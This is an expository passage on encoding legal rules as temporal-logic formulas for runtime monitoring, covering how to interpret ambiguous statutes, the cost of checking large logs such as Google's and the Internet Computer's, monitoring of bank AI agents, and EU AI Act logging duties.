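Laws often use terms such as "reasonable", "practicable" and "without undue delay" because no fixed number would suit every case. A monitor needs a condition it can evaluate, so whoever writes the formula must either leave the term for a person to judge or replace it with something measurable.

DeYoung and colleagues used a constant, c, for the time a customer needs to respond to GLBA's opt-out notice, but left "practicable" undefined in HIPAA's rule on unconscious patients. Their formula for the HIPAA rule requires that no offer was practicable before the hospital made one.

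A measurable substitute can change the meaning. An Ontario law says that nobody should access health information that is inaccurate or out of date. Feng and colleagues formalize this as a rule that any value someone reads must be the last one recorded:

```
access(d, v) IMPLIES
  ((no other value recorded for d) SINCE
   (update(d, v) OR collect(d, v)))
```

The formula detects the use of an old copy of a record, which is useful, but it cannot check whether the record itself is accurate. If a patient moves house and tells nobody, the old address passes the check. So does a wrong blood type that someone entered on the first day and never corrected.

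A fixed deadline has similar shortcomings. Under the 30-day version of "without undue delay", a bank passes if it waits until day 29 to delete Alice's address, even if it could have done so in a minute, but fails if a flood delays the deletion until day 31. An auditor could use two deadlines instead. Deletions within one day would pass, those after more than 30 days would count as violations unless the bank had a good explanation, and a person would judge a sample of the rest. This keeps the standard open for the cases that depend most on their facts, but it requires more human work.

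A bank might prefer to derive the limit from data. When Basin and colleagues monitored the Internet Computer, they compared the number of messages each machine logged in ten minutes with the median for its group, and flagged machines well outside the usual range. They suggest that machine learning could define typical behavior in future. But typical conduct is a poor guide to a legal standard, because if a bank takes three weeks over every deletion, its median is also three weeks and no deletion looks slow.

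This gap comes from the law, and lawmakers often leave it on purpose. Agents may change how long a delay is reasonable. Two weeks may be reasonable for an office whose staff search paper files, but it is harder to defend if an agent could have found and deleted the address as soon as Alice asked.

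## Disagreement over what a regulation requires

Two people can write different formulas for the same rule even when the rule contains an exact number. The law may support more than one defensible reading. Either person may also misread the law, or understand it but express it incorrectly in the logic.

An auditor can often tell these causes apart with a short invented log. If the formula gives a different verdict on the log from the one the coder intended, the coder has misused the logic. If the formula gives the intended verdict but the regulation's text or a court decision rules it out, the coder has misread the law. If two well-informed lawyers disagree about the verdict, the law is ambiguous, and more careful coding won't settle the disagreement.

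### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, a post on an Oxford University blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. The law on speeding looks easy to automate because, as the post explains, speeding is a strict liability offense, so nobody has to prove what the driver knew or intended. A sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) names the researchers as Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti.

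The programmers had to make a choice that police officers with speed guns rarely face. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers ask whether each reading above the limit is a separate offense or whether consecutive readings form a single one. They also ask whether a longer stretch of speeding is a more serious offense. For one car and a limit of 65, the two ways of counting are

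```
Each reading:
  speed(v) AND v > 65

Each stretch:
  speed(v) AND v > 65 AND NOT PREVIOUS EXISTS w. (speed(w) AND w > 65)
```

If the sensor takes a reading every second and the driver exceeds the limit in three stretches totaling ten minutes, the first formula yields 600 violations and the second yields 3, even though both coders read the speed limit correctly.

The same question arises if a bank's agent exports the data of 10,000 customers who have all withdrawn consent. MonPoly lists 10,000 violations if the customer is a free variable and one if EXISTS binds it. The difference could matter a great deal if the law sets a fine for each breach.

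### Coders working on the same copyright law

For *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants separately encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, they encoded four sections on fair dealing, which allows some copying without permission for purposes such as research or news reporting. They then spent two hours agreeing on names for basic terms and separately encoded three sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

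*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a similar experiment with eight law students in Dhaka, who worked in two groups of four. The researchers trained them to build each term in a fixed way from the subject, verb and object of a sentence. The groups encoded the sections on coverage and infringement while the researchers monitored their work, then encoded the fair dealing sections and one other section independently.

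Both experiments measured how many terms and rules the encodings had in common, then repeated the comparison after removing superficial differences. Witt and colleagues standardized names and formatting, while the researchers in the 2025 experiment matched terms and rules that had the same meaning.

| Who encoded the law, and how | Shared terms | Shared terms after matching | Shared rules | Shared rules after matching |
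|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants, independently | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Three assistants, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Two student groups, independently | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Two student groups, with monitoring | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Agreeing on terms seems to help, but these experiments can't show by how much. Both experiments used the fair dealing sections for independent work and the other sections for work with help, so some of the improvement may be because the other sections were easier. The high agreement under monitoring may also partly reflect the researchers' own reading of the Act.

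The overlap between two encodings' rules is also an imperfect measure of whether they give the same verdicts. One assistant treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into several. Witt and colleagues prefer splitting it because an Australian court has considered the two purposes separately. But either purpose is enough for the exception to apply, so both versions can give the same verdict.

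Two encodings that look equivalent can also give different verdicts. One section gives copyright owners an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals, except for computer programs. One assistant made "not a computer program" a condition of the right, while another wrote a general rule and a stronger rule for the exception. Witt and colleagues call both technically sound. But in this logic, a rule applies only once all its conditions have been established. If the record doesn't show whether a work is a computer program, only the second version establishes the right. An auditor with an incomplete log could therefore get different results from the two versions.

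Other differences look more like mistakes. Section 40(2) lists five matters that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether copying for research is fair. Two assistants encoded these as duties, but the third encoded them as plain facts, although the section says "shall". Only one assistant mentions how much of the work was copied in the encodings that Witt and colleagues print, so the other two missed part of the law unless they covered this elsewhere.

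### Ambiguity in HIPAA and GLBA

Maxwell and Antón's earlier paper, *Using Production Rules to Aid Security Requirements Acquisition from Legal Texts*, translates four sections of HIPAA's Privacy Rule into Prolog. They distinguish intentional ambiguity, which lets a law cover a wide range of cases, from ambiguity caused by unclear drafting.

One section of HIPAA lets a hospital deny patients access to their records if a health professional judges that access is "reasonably likely to endanger" someone's life or physical safety. HIPAA does not specify how likely the harm must be or how much evidence the professional needs. Maxwell and Antón's rule for this section checks only whether a professional has made this determination, which leaves the judgement to a person. If nobody has recorded a determination, Prolog treats the condition as false.

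When a regulation is unclear, whoever encodes it must choose an interpretation. GLBA §6802(c), the clause on passing on a bank's data, refers to a hypothetical disclosure by the bank, and DeYoung and colleagues had to choose the time at which that disclosure must be lawful. Requiring this time to be strictly earlier than the actual disclosure also affects the logic, because each reference then leads further into the past. Two banks' disclosures can no longer depend on each other in a circle, so the greatest and least fixed points are the same.

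That clause also has a loophole. Its wording clearly leaves out companies further down the chain, and DeYoung and colleagues think it therefore fails to achieve what Congress intended. An auditor who used their broader formula would report breaches of a rule that Congress did not enact, so the auditor should label the results as based on a proposed reading.

### Mistakes that reviewers can miss

HIPAA requires hospitals and insurers to let patients request limits on the use or disclosure of their data for treatment, payment or health care operations. Maxwell and Antón wrote twelve rules for this requirement. They paired use and disclosure with each of the three purposes, and for each of the six pairs they wrote one rule for the patient's right and another for the matching permission.

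As printed, all six permission rules apply only when the organization discloses data for its health care operations. So if an insurer only uses a patient's data for payment, the patient has a right to request a limit but no permission to request it. This looks like a copying error. The shorter version, in which one permission rule covers all six cases, doesn't have this problem.

Legal review does not always catch such mistakes. In 2018, Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos presented two workshop papers on having legal experts validate GDPR formulas, using the DAPRECO formula for Article 7(1) as their example. Hublet and colleagues later found the timing error in that formula. They report that the experts had judged formulas on accuracy, completeness, correctness, consistency and conciseness.

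Those criteria are sensible, but applying them requires understanding the formula first. Asking the experts to judge a concrete case, with consent given on one day and processing on a later one, might have exposed the error. Witt and colleagues recommend such tests, based on decided cases where possible, although they ran only a few themselves.

### Translation by language models

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate company manuals into temporal logic formulas, then uses the formulas to guide and block an agent's tool calls. Another model reads the same manuals, writes example runs and labels each run as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the formulas' results with these labels.

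If the formulas don't match the labels, the translator revises the formulas or disputes the labels by citing the manual. A third model settles any remaining disagreements. The process ends when the formulas match the labels or after a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, an agent must check the distance of a route before it books travel. The formula has to track each route separately, or a check of Toronto–Chicago would permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. A test run with two routes can catch that mistake.

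Tests are less likely to catch an assumption shared by the models. Suppose the agent checked the same route last month, and the manual does not specify whether that check still counts. If both models exclude it, the formulas match the labels and nobody notices the ambiguity. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement in their process does not prove the formulas correct. They add that people also find this work difficult, citing studies by Czepa and colleagues (2019) and Greenman and colleagues (2023).

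Agents guided by MENTOR followed procedures more often than agents without it on three benchmarks covering eight domains. This is indirect evidence that the formulas were useful, but it doesn't measure how many requirements the models translated correctly. Company manuals are also an easier case than statutes, because a company can clarify its own manual.

More capable models should misread regulations less often and make fewer logical errors. They could also list the possible readings of an ambiguous clause and predict which one a court would choose. But until a court or legislature settles the question, a prediction does not make the other readings wrong.

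### One deposit under two readings

Suppose Alice left her $12,000 in the bank's night-deposit box on day 6, and the bank counted the money and posted it to her account on day 9. The log has an additional event, post(t1), on day 9. The bank still reports the deposit on day 24.

The bank has 15 days after the day of the transaction to file. A coder who had only that sentence could start the clock when Alice left the money or when the bank posted it:

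```
From the deposit:
  (deposit(p, t, a) AND a > 10000) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,15] report(t)

From posting:
  (post(t) AND ONCE (deposit(p, t, a) AND a > 10000))
  IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,15] report(t)
```

The deadline is day 21 under the first formula and day 24 under the second. The second formula also contains a logical error. EVENTUALLY looks only forward from day 9, so it misses a report that the bank filed on day 7. The coder can correct this by replacing the last part with

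```
(ONCE report(t)) OR EVENTUALLY[0,15] report(t)
```

| Day of the report | From the deposit | From posting, as first written | From posting, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Passes | Violation | Passes |
| 20 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 24 | Violation | Passes | Passes |
| 25 | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The result for day 7 is wrong because neither reading penalizes early filing. The results for day 24 differ because the coders read the rule differently.

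Other parts of the regulations may settle the question. Witt and colleagues advise coders to read a provision in the context of the whole act, including its definitions, and then consider its purpose before writing any code. Here the purpose favors counting from the deposit date, since a bank could delay its own deadline if the count began when it posted the money. If doubt remains, the auditor should report the filing on day 24 as a violation under one reading and explain the other.

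### Who decides what the law means

The bank has to decide when to file before any court has ruled on the question. It fixes one reading whether it trains staff, programs a reminder or writes a formula. A formula states the choice precisely, so a regulator or the bank's lawyers can dispute the use of post(t) in one line. The same choice might be hard to find in a large program or in an office's habits. DeYoung and colleagues found the GLBA loophole because writing a formula forced them to read the clause closely.

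However, writing a rule as a formula can leave legal decisions to people with no authority to make them. Witt and colleagues describe encoded rules as one subjective interpretation of the law. In Australia, only the courts can settle a statute's meaning conclusively, and they cannot advise coders before there is a real dispute. An engineer may not realize that choosing between deposit and post is a legal decision.

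Software can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone corrects it. Witt and colleagues give the example of "robodebt", an Australian system that matched data to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Legal errors in the system led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts. A class action over the debts led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

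Whether a formula can be challenged in practice depends on who sees its results. If it interprets the regulation too strictly, the monitor reports a violation and the bank has a reason to object. But if the interpretation is too lenient, the monitor reports nothing, and the affected customers may never learn that the interpretation was open to question. Publishing the formula helps only if those customers, or someone acting for them, can understand it.

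Formulas are therefore easier to justify in an audit, where a reported violation starts an inquiry, than in a system that automatically imposes a debt or refuses a service. Even in an audit, someone should review the interpretations of the regulation that lead to no reported violations.

### Remedies and their costs

Maxwell and Antón include the number of the relevant HIPAA paragraph in each right, duty and permission. A lawyer can then check a result against its source, and a coder can find the rules affected by an amendment. This takes little work, but one paragraph number is often not enough. For example, GLBA defines a consumer to include the person's legal representative, so DeYoung and colleagues had to change how they represented sending a message throughout their GLBA formulas. A formula's record should also list the definitions it uses, any court decisions it relies on, and the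 interpretations the coder rejected.

An auditor can formalize several readings of a regulation, check the same log against each, and separate violations under every reading from those under only some. This shows which ambiguities matter in practice. For example, if the bank always files within ten days, nobody needs to decide which day the deadline is counted from. The auditor could check the two bans on using erased data in the same way.

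Writing every formula twice takes a lot of work. The 2025 paper reports anecdotally that a proficient coder can encode four or five pages of law a day, and that burnout is common. Maxwell and Antón's later work on HIPAA was slower, at about one page per eight-hour day. The number of versions can also grow quickly, since a formula with five independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has 32.

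Language models could produce parallel versions with much less work. An auditor could ask for several independent translations and examine only the log entries on which they disagree. This would miss any mistake that all the translations share, so a lawyer should also check a sample of the entries on which they agree.

A regulator could publish official formulas, or a legislature could draft a law and its code together. Either would give firms a common reading and save them from having to write their own formulas. But an error in an official formula would affect every firm that used it, and a court might still reject the regulator's reading. Each firm would also have to map its own log entries to the events in the official formulas, and could make mistakes.

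### When the law changes

An auditor needs to know which version of a rule applied to each event. Suppose a new law cuts the limit for deleting data from 30 days to 15 and takes effect on day 20. Alice asked the bank to delete her address on day 10. The law might treat her pending request in any of three ways:

| Treatment of earlier requests | Deadline for Alice's request | If the bank deletes on day 30 |
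|---|---|---|
| They keep the 30-day limit | Day 40 | Passes |
| They get 15 days from the change | Day 35 | Passes |
| The 15 days run from the request | Day 25 | Violation |

In the original log, the bank deleted the address on day 45, which is too late under all three. The new law may specify what happens to earlier requests. If it doesn't, a lawyer may rely on the presumption that legislation is not retrospective, which Witt and colleagues include among their aids to interpretation. To keep the old limit for earlier requests, the coder can record the change as an event, new_limit, and use two formulas:

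```
(request_deletion(p, d) AND NOT ONCE new_limit)
IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30] delete(p, d)

(request_deletion(p, d) AND ONCE new_limit)
IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,15] delete(p, d)
```

An auditor can run these formulas on a stored log from the beginning, but a live monitor may no longer have the earlier events. In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) study when such a monitor can switch formulas using only the information it has kept.

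Their example is a registry that must notify people within 30 days. Shortening the limit to 15 days causes no difficulty, because the monitor already tracks how long each notice has been outstanding. Lengthening it again could be harder. Once 15 days have passed, a monitor that stores as little as possible may record only that the notice is late, and that record would not show whether 20 days have passed or 40.

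For temporal logics without individuals, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider prove that a program can determine whether a given switch is possible, although this can take impractically long. They define a switch as successful if the monitor's verdicts from then on are the same as if it had used the new formula from the start. Under this definition, the new 15-day limit for Alice's request would run from day 10. A switch can therefore meet the definition and still apply the wrong transitional rule.

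A court ruling usually requires a different kind of update, because courts generally decide what the law already meant. If a court rules next year that the reporting period starts when a customer leaves the money, the bank's filing on day 24 was late all along. The auditor should correct the formula for the earlier period and run it again on the old log. Each version of the formula therefore needs two dates: the date the legal rule took effect and the date the auditor adopted that reading.

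## The cost of checking very large logs

An auditor who checks a log under several readings of a rule, or runs a corrected formula on past years, has to reprocess the whole log each time. This takes no noticeable time for Alice's eight events, but with billions of events a single formula can take hundreds of hours of computing, and the auditor has to spread the work over many machines.

### What makes a check expensive

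The monitor has to read every event, so the event rate sets the minimum amount of work. Schneider, Basin and colleagues report in *Scalable Online First-Order Monitoring* that existing monitors keep up with a few thousand events per second. Krstić and Schneider write that delay and memory use also depend on the complexity of the rule and the mix of event types.

The monitor's memory use depends on which records each rule requires it to keep. A bank with 10 million customers may need 10 million rows for the consent rule alone. For the reporting rule, a longer deadline or a finer clock increases the number of open records. With one time point per second, 15 days contain about 1.3 million time points.

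Two formulas with the same meaning can also differ greatly in cost. Basin and colleagues recommend applying EXISTS as early as possible. Suppose a log has 1,000 visits by 10 customers, and the bank has 100 open branches:

```
EXISTS v. (visit(v, p) AND open(b))
(EXISTS v. visit(v, p)) AND open(b)
```

For the first formula, the monitor pairs every visit with every branch, which gives 100,000 rows, and then drops the visit numbers. For the second, it first reduces the visits to 10 customers, so it produces only 1,000 rows.

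### Splitting a log into slices

Basin, Caronni and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable Offline Monitoring*, divide a log into slices that different machines can check separately. They prove that checking all the slices finds the same violations as checking the whole log.

An auditor can slice by data, giving each machine certain values of one variable in the formula. An event goes into a slice if it could affect the verdict for those values. If an event doesn't contain the chosen variable, it may matter to every value, so every slice needs a copy. The reporting rule shows why the choice of variable matters. Suppose Alice makes deposit t1, Bob makes deposit t2, and the bank reports both:

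| Slice by | First slice | Second slice |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | deposit(alice, t1, 12000), report(t1), report(t2) | deposit(bob, t2, 15000), report(t1), report(t2) |
| Transaction | deposit(alice, t1, 12000), report(t1) | deposit(bob, t2, 15000), report(t2) |

Slicing the log by transaction copies no events, but slicing it by customer copies every report into every slice, because the report event has no customer field. With 10,000 slices, the machines would read each report 10,000 times.

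The other method is to slice the log by time. A machine that checks one week of deposits also needs the next 15 days of reports, or it would flag deposits that the bank reported on time. It reads 22 days of log to check 7, so together the machines read the whole log about three times. With 90-day slices, each machine reads 105 days, which adds only 17% to the reading, but fewer machines can share the work. Each machine ignores violations outside its own period, because another machine checks those days with the later entries needed.

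*Scalable offline monitoring of temporal specifications*, the journal version of the 2014 paper, shows how to calculate the overlap between slices from the time intervals in any formula. For example, the rule on customers with a recent suspicious transaction looks back 30 days for an earlier transaction, then up to 5 days forward from that transaction for a report. It also allows 2 days to report the new transaction. A slice therefore needs 30 extra days before its period and 5 after it. The consent rule is better suited to slicing by customer because it has no time limit, so time slices would have to reach back to the start of the log.

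### Two years of logs at Google

Basin and colleagues applied slicing to logs from more than 35,000 computers that Google's staff used to reach sensitive resources. The computers uploaded about 1 TB of log data a day. The researchers extracted only the events their rules needed, about 600 MB a day, or less than a thousandth of the data. Over about two years, they extracted 26 billion events, which took up 0.4 TB compressed.

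The log contained about 1,000 events per computer per day. About 91% of them were routine signals that a computer was running or connected to the company's network.

Every event included the name of a computer, so the researchers could slice the log by computer without duplicating any events. They divided the computers among 10,000 slices, averaging three or four computers each, and checked the slices on 1,000 machines. They also removed time points with no events from each slice. This is safe for their six rules but not for every formula, because a formula may require that something be absent at some time point, and an empty time point may be the only one that satisfies it.

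| Rule | Whole job (h:min) | Slowest slice (h:min) | Total checking time (machine-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in credentials takes at least 1 second | 2:04 | 0:46 | 21.4 |
| A computer may authenticate only if updated in the last 3 days | 2:10 | 0:51 | 21.4 |
| Remote login sessions last at most 24 hours | 11:56 | 10:40 | 22.7 |
| Computers in use on the network update at least every 3 days | 2:32 | 1:06 | 21.3 |
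| An update finishes within 30 minutes of the download | 2:28 | 1:01 | 21.3 |
| A computer may skip an update only if updated in the last 24 hours | 2:13 | 0:48 | 21.1 |

The rule on remote logins took almost 12 hours to check because a few large slices took much longer than the rest. Its total checking time across all slices was only slightly higher than that of the other rules. The formula has to establish that a computer stayed connected for a day, since a disconnection ends the session. This requires nested operators, which were slow on the largest slices. The median slice was 61 MB, and the largest was 1.8 GB. Basin and colleagues suggest splitting such slices further, or stopping the check after a set time and accepting that it may miss violations in them.

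Each machine processed about 600 to 3,500 events per second, based on dividing the 26 billion events by 1,000 machines and the length of each job. These figures include the time spent slicing, moving data and waiting for the slowest slice. The rate was about 14,000 events per second per machine when counting only the time spent checking. At that rate, one machine could check a day of Google's events against one rule in about 42 minutes.

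An auditor could work even faster than these rates suggest. The rule on typing credentials concerns only 8 million events, but the researchers used the same slices for all six rules, so MonPoly read all 26 billion. At 14,000 events per second, one machine could have read the relevant 8 million in under ten minutes. However, the times don't include extracting the events from the original logs.

Basin and colleagues did not publish the violations because the data were sensitive, but they report that grouping the violations revealed common causes. For example, some people used a computer for sensitive work on a Monday before it had updated after the weekend. The results also helped show when updates had stopped working properly on certain types of computer.

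### Keeping up with a live system

Results from a stored log can come half a day later, but a live monitor has to process events at least as fast as they arrive. In *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, Basin, Dietiker and colleagues tested whether a monitor could keep up with a platform of over 1,200 machines that run blockchain applications. The machines write about 1,500 log entries per second, or over 400 GB a day.

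The researchers wrote eight rules. Four of them needed detailed entries that the machines record only during tests, to limit the load on the logging system. They tried the other four on three hours of logs from normal operation. A program converted 16.9 million log entries into 1.55 million events, an average of 144 events for each second of logged operation.

| Rule | Result on the live stream |
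|---|---|
| No machine logs an error or a critical problem | Kept up |
| No data center has more than two unplanned reboots in 30 minutes | Kept up |
| No machine logs far more or less than its group | Fell steadily behind after about 13 minutes |
| No machine receives connections from outside its group | Fell behind at once |

In a separate test on the stored log, checking each of the two rules that kept up took 3.5 to 3.9 milliseconds per event, including the conversion, or about 250 to 280 events per second. That is far below the rates at Google. One likely reason is that each Google slice covered only a few computers, while this monitor followed all the machines together.

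For the two rules on which the monitor fell behind, it had to store many copies of the list that assigns machines to groups, in proportion to the number of time points. Running several monitors in parallel helped but did not solve the problem, and Basin and colleagues suspect this is because their method of slicing left each monitor with as many time points as before. Adding machines is therefore not always enough, and the auditor may need to rewrite the rule or use fewer time points.

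Better software can also help. In their retrospective, Basin and colleagues describe StaticMon, which generates a separate program for each formula and is faster than MonPoly on many benchmarks. HashMon, another version, replaces long strings with short codes. This cut memory use by a third on a set of Amazon product reviews. The method might also suit agent logs, which contain a lot of text, but the codes are random and two different texts could occasionally receive the same one.

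### Logs with no common order

Nokia's project on mobile phone data had a different difficulty, because several systems handled the data and each kept its own log. *Monitoring Usage-Control Policies in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2011) describes an application that produced millions of entries a day. The later Google study covered about 100 times as many events, which puts the Nokia logs at roughly 260 million.

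The order of events was therefore a bigger problem than the volume of the logs. Suppose Alice withdraws consent in the bank's app at 10:15:07, and the agent's log shows that it shared her data at 10:15:07. The agent broke the consent rule if the withdrawal came first but not if the sharing did, and the two logs do not show which came first.

Trying every possible order is rarely practical, since ten events in the same second can occur in over 3.6 million orders. Basin, Harvan and colleagues (2013), in *Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems*, instead identified types of formula for which checking one order is enough. The retrospective distinguishes two groups:

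- An *interleaving-sufficient* formula gives the same verdict for every order of events with equal timestamps, so the monitor can use any of them.
- A *collapse-sufficient* formula also allows the monitor to merge all events with the same timestamp into one time point.

An auditor can sometimes rewrite a formula so that order no longer matters. With timestamps in days, the reporting rule flags a deposit if the bank's report on it appears earlier in the trace on the same day, because EVENTUALLY looks only forward. This version accepts the report:

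```
(deposit(p, t, a) AND a > 10000)
IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,15] ONCE[0,0] report(t)
```

ONCE[0,0] looks back over time points with the same timestamp. The formulas in the Google study use the same device.

This repair does not work for the consent rule, because the verdict should depend on whether Alice withdrew consent before or after the sharing. Merging the two events would produce a violation, but the auditor should report that the order is unknown. The bank could prevent the problem by numbering each change to a customer's consent and having the software around the agent log the number it checked before sharing.

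Even when timestamps differ, they may give the wrong order because the clocks may be wrong. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, point out that two timestamps establish an order only if they differ by more than the combined error of both clocks. If the app's clock may be wrong by 2 seconds and the agent's by 3, a withdrawal logged 4 seconds before a sharing may still have happened after it. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, in which only about 74% had clocks within 10 seconds of the correct time.

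### Entries that arrive late

MonPoly must receive events in time order. If a network fault delays the record of Alice's withdrawal by an hour, a live monitor may already have treated the agent's sharing of her data as compliant. Holding back all events for a fixed period and sorting them can fix this, but it delays every alarm and still fails if an entry arrives after the period ends.

POLIMON accepts events in any order. It builds on the three-valued verdicts in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017). To rule out a missing entry, the monitor needs evidence that a stretch of log is complete. For example, if the systems that write the log number their entries consecutively, nothing can be missing between entries 41 and 42.

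This slows checking and limits what the rules can express. The prototype processed hundreds of events per second. Its language can store a value from one event and compare it with values from later events, as in a rule that a customer who makes a transaction of at least $2,000 must make no other for three days. But it cannot quantify over people and data as freely as MFOTL can.

TimelyMon, a later monitor from the same group, removes much of that restriction. It supports the MFOTL formulas that a monitor can evaluate with finite tables, and the auditor can add processors to speed it up. It can also report a violation before the formula's time limit expires, while MonPoly waits until then. However, each event must carry the correct time point and timestamp, so TimelyMon can handle a record of Alice's withdrawal that arrives late, but not two logs whose combined order of events is unknown.

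### An estimate for a bank's agents

Suppose a large bank's agents hold 1 million conversations a day, each with 20 events that are relevant to some rule. This makes 20 million events a day, just over half the daily volume in the Google study, or about 230 per second on average. Suppose also that the bank checks 100 formulas and pays 10 cents per machine-hour.

At the rates from Google's complete jobs, one machine takes 1.6 to 9.3 hours to check a day's events against one formula. Checking all 100 formulas takes about 160 to 930 machine-hours and costs $16 to $93. At 250 events per second, the rate on the Internet Computer, it would cost about $220. A few formulas might still be too slow to check, like the two that fell behind there.

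A language model could read the same events instead. If each event takes 50 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and a million tokens cost $1, reading the day's events once costs $1,000. Checking the 30-day limit on deletions in monthly batches would double the cost to $2,000 a day, because the model would have to read each month together with the next one, for the same reason that time slices overlap.

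The difference in cost depends heavily on the model's price. If that price fell by 90%, a single reading of the log would cost $100, about as much as the monitor. The main argument for the monitor would then be its reliability, since Alamdari and colleagues found that a model lost accuracy when it searched long logs for breaches of many rules.

If an important event appears only in the text of a conversation, a language model may also have to read that text and extract the event for the monitor. Reading every conversation, at 5,000 tokens each, would cost $5,000 a day, far more than checking the resulting events. The bank can avoid much of this cost by recording consents, disclosures and deletions as structured events when they happen.

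People are likely to cost more than either kind of computing. If the monitor flags one event in 10,000, the bank has 2,000 cases a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 333 hours, or roughly $16,700 at $50 an hour:

| Daily task | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Checking 100 formulas with a monitor | $16 to $220 |
| Reading the events once with a language model | $1,000 |
| Reading all conversations to extract events | $5,000 |
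| Reviewing one flagged event in 10,000 | $16,700 |

The last figure is the least certain. If only one event in a million needs review, the cost falls to about $170. Many flagged events may also have the same cause, as they did at Google, so a reviewer could deal with hundreds at once. A bank with thousands of cases a day would save more by grouping them and correcting imprecise formulas than by buying a faster monitor.

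Building the mapping from log entries to legal events also takes staff time. The amount depends on how many kinds of entry there are and how often they change, rather than on the number of events. On the Internet Computer, the researchers had to ask engineers to explain existing entries and add missing information. They abandoned some rules because the necessary entries were impractical to record.

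The mapping also needed maintenance. Engineers often changed the wording of log messages, so the conversion program no longer recognized them. Basin and colleagues added tests to catch this and recommend logging in fixed, structured fields. An entry can also keep its wording but change its meaning, for instance when a developer moves the logging command to a different place in the program. The conversion then continues without an error, and Basin and colleagues describe detecting such changes as an open problem.

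## What the law requires agent logs to record

An auditor can map a log entry to a legal event only if the entry exists. Some laws require firms to keep logs, but these duties are separate from the ones an auditor checks the log against. For example, the GDPR bars the bank from sharing Alice's data for marketing without a legal ground, whereas a logging law requires the bank's systems to record what they did. A bank could comply with either law while breaking the other, for instance by sharing data only with consent but keeping no log to show it.

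### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* names credit scoring, résumé screening and insurance pricing among these purposes. An agent that decided on Bob's loan would therefore probably be high-risk, but Alice's agent, which handles marketing, deposits and deletions, probably would not be.

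The logging rule, which the European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces in full, is short. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to:

- identifying situations that may lead to a risk or to a substantial modification of the system
- monitoring by the provider, the company that supplies the system, once it is on the market
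- monitoring by the deployer, the organization that uses the system

Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't specify any fields, including timestamps, for Bob's loan agent.

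Firms therefore have to infer the fields from the purposes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a plausible reading of the purposes, but an authority could accept less, since Article 12 does not mention roles, delegation or oversight.

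Article 19, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with their financial records, so other retention periods may apply to them.

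Six months of logs is enough to check a 15-day or 30-day deadline, but not a yearly notice. It can also be too short for the consent rule. If Alice consented two years ago and the log goes back only six months, the monitor reports every lawful sharing as a violation, unless the bank adds her consent to the start of the trace.

The duty to keep a log can itself become a rule that a monitor checks. With k for a log file and six months counted as 184 days, the longest they can be, the formula is

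```
ALWAYS FORALL k.
  delete_log(k) IMPLIES NOT ONCE[0,183] write_log(k)
```

The bank would have to store these events somewhere other than in file k, or deleting the file would also delete the evidence.

Article 26 also contains duties of conduct. If a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A monitor can check the order of these messages, but "immediately" does not specify a fixed period, and someone must judge whether an incident was serious.

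None of these rules applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date, partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that the rules will now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the logging requirements if other EU law gives equivalent protection.

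Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This exemption could cause disputes because firms often replace an agent's underlying model or add tools, and the amended article does not define a significant change.

### Hospitals and brokers

HIPAA's one-sentence audit-control rule, in the eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires hospitals and other covered organizations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. It doesn't specify which fields to log, but it does require the activity to be examined, which a temporal monitor could help with.

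The same section allows access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights, and requires a unique name or number for each user. The US health department's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (HHS, 2017) describes audit trails as covering the activity of application processes as well as users. An agent's actions therefore belong in the trail. But if the agent works through a nurse's account, the trail will attribute its actions to the nurse.

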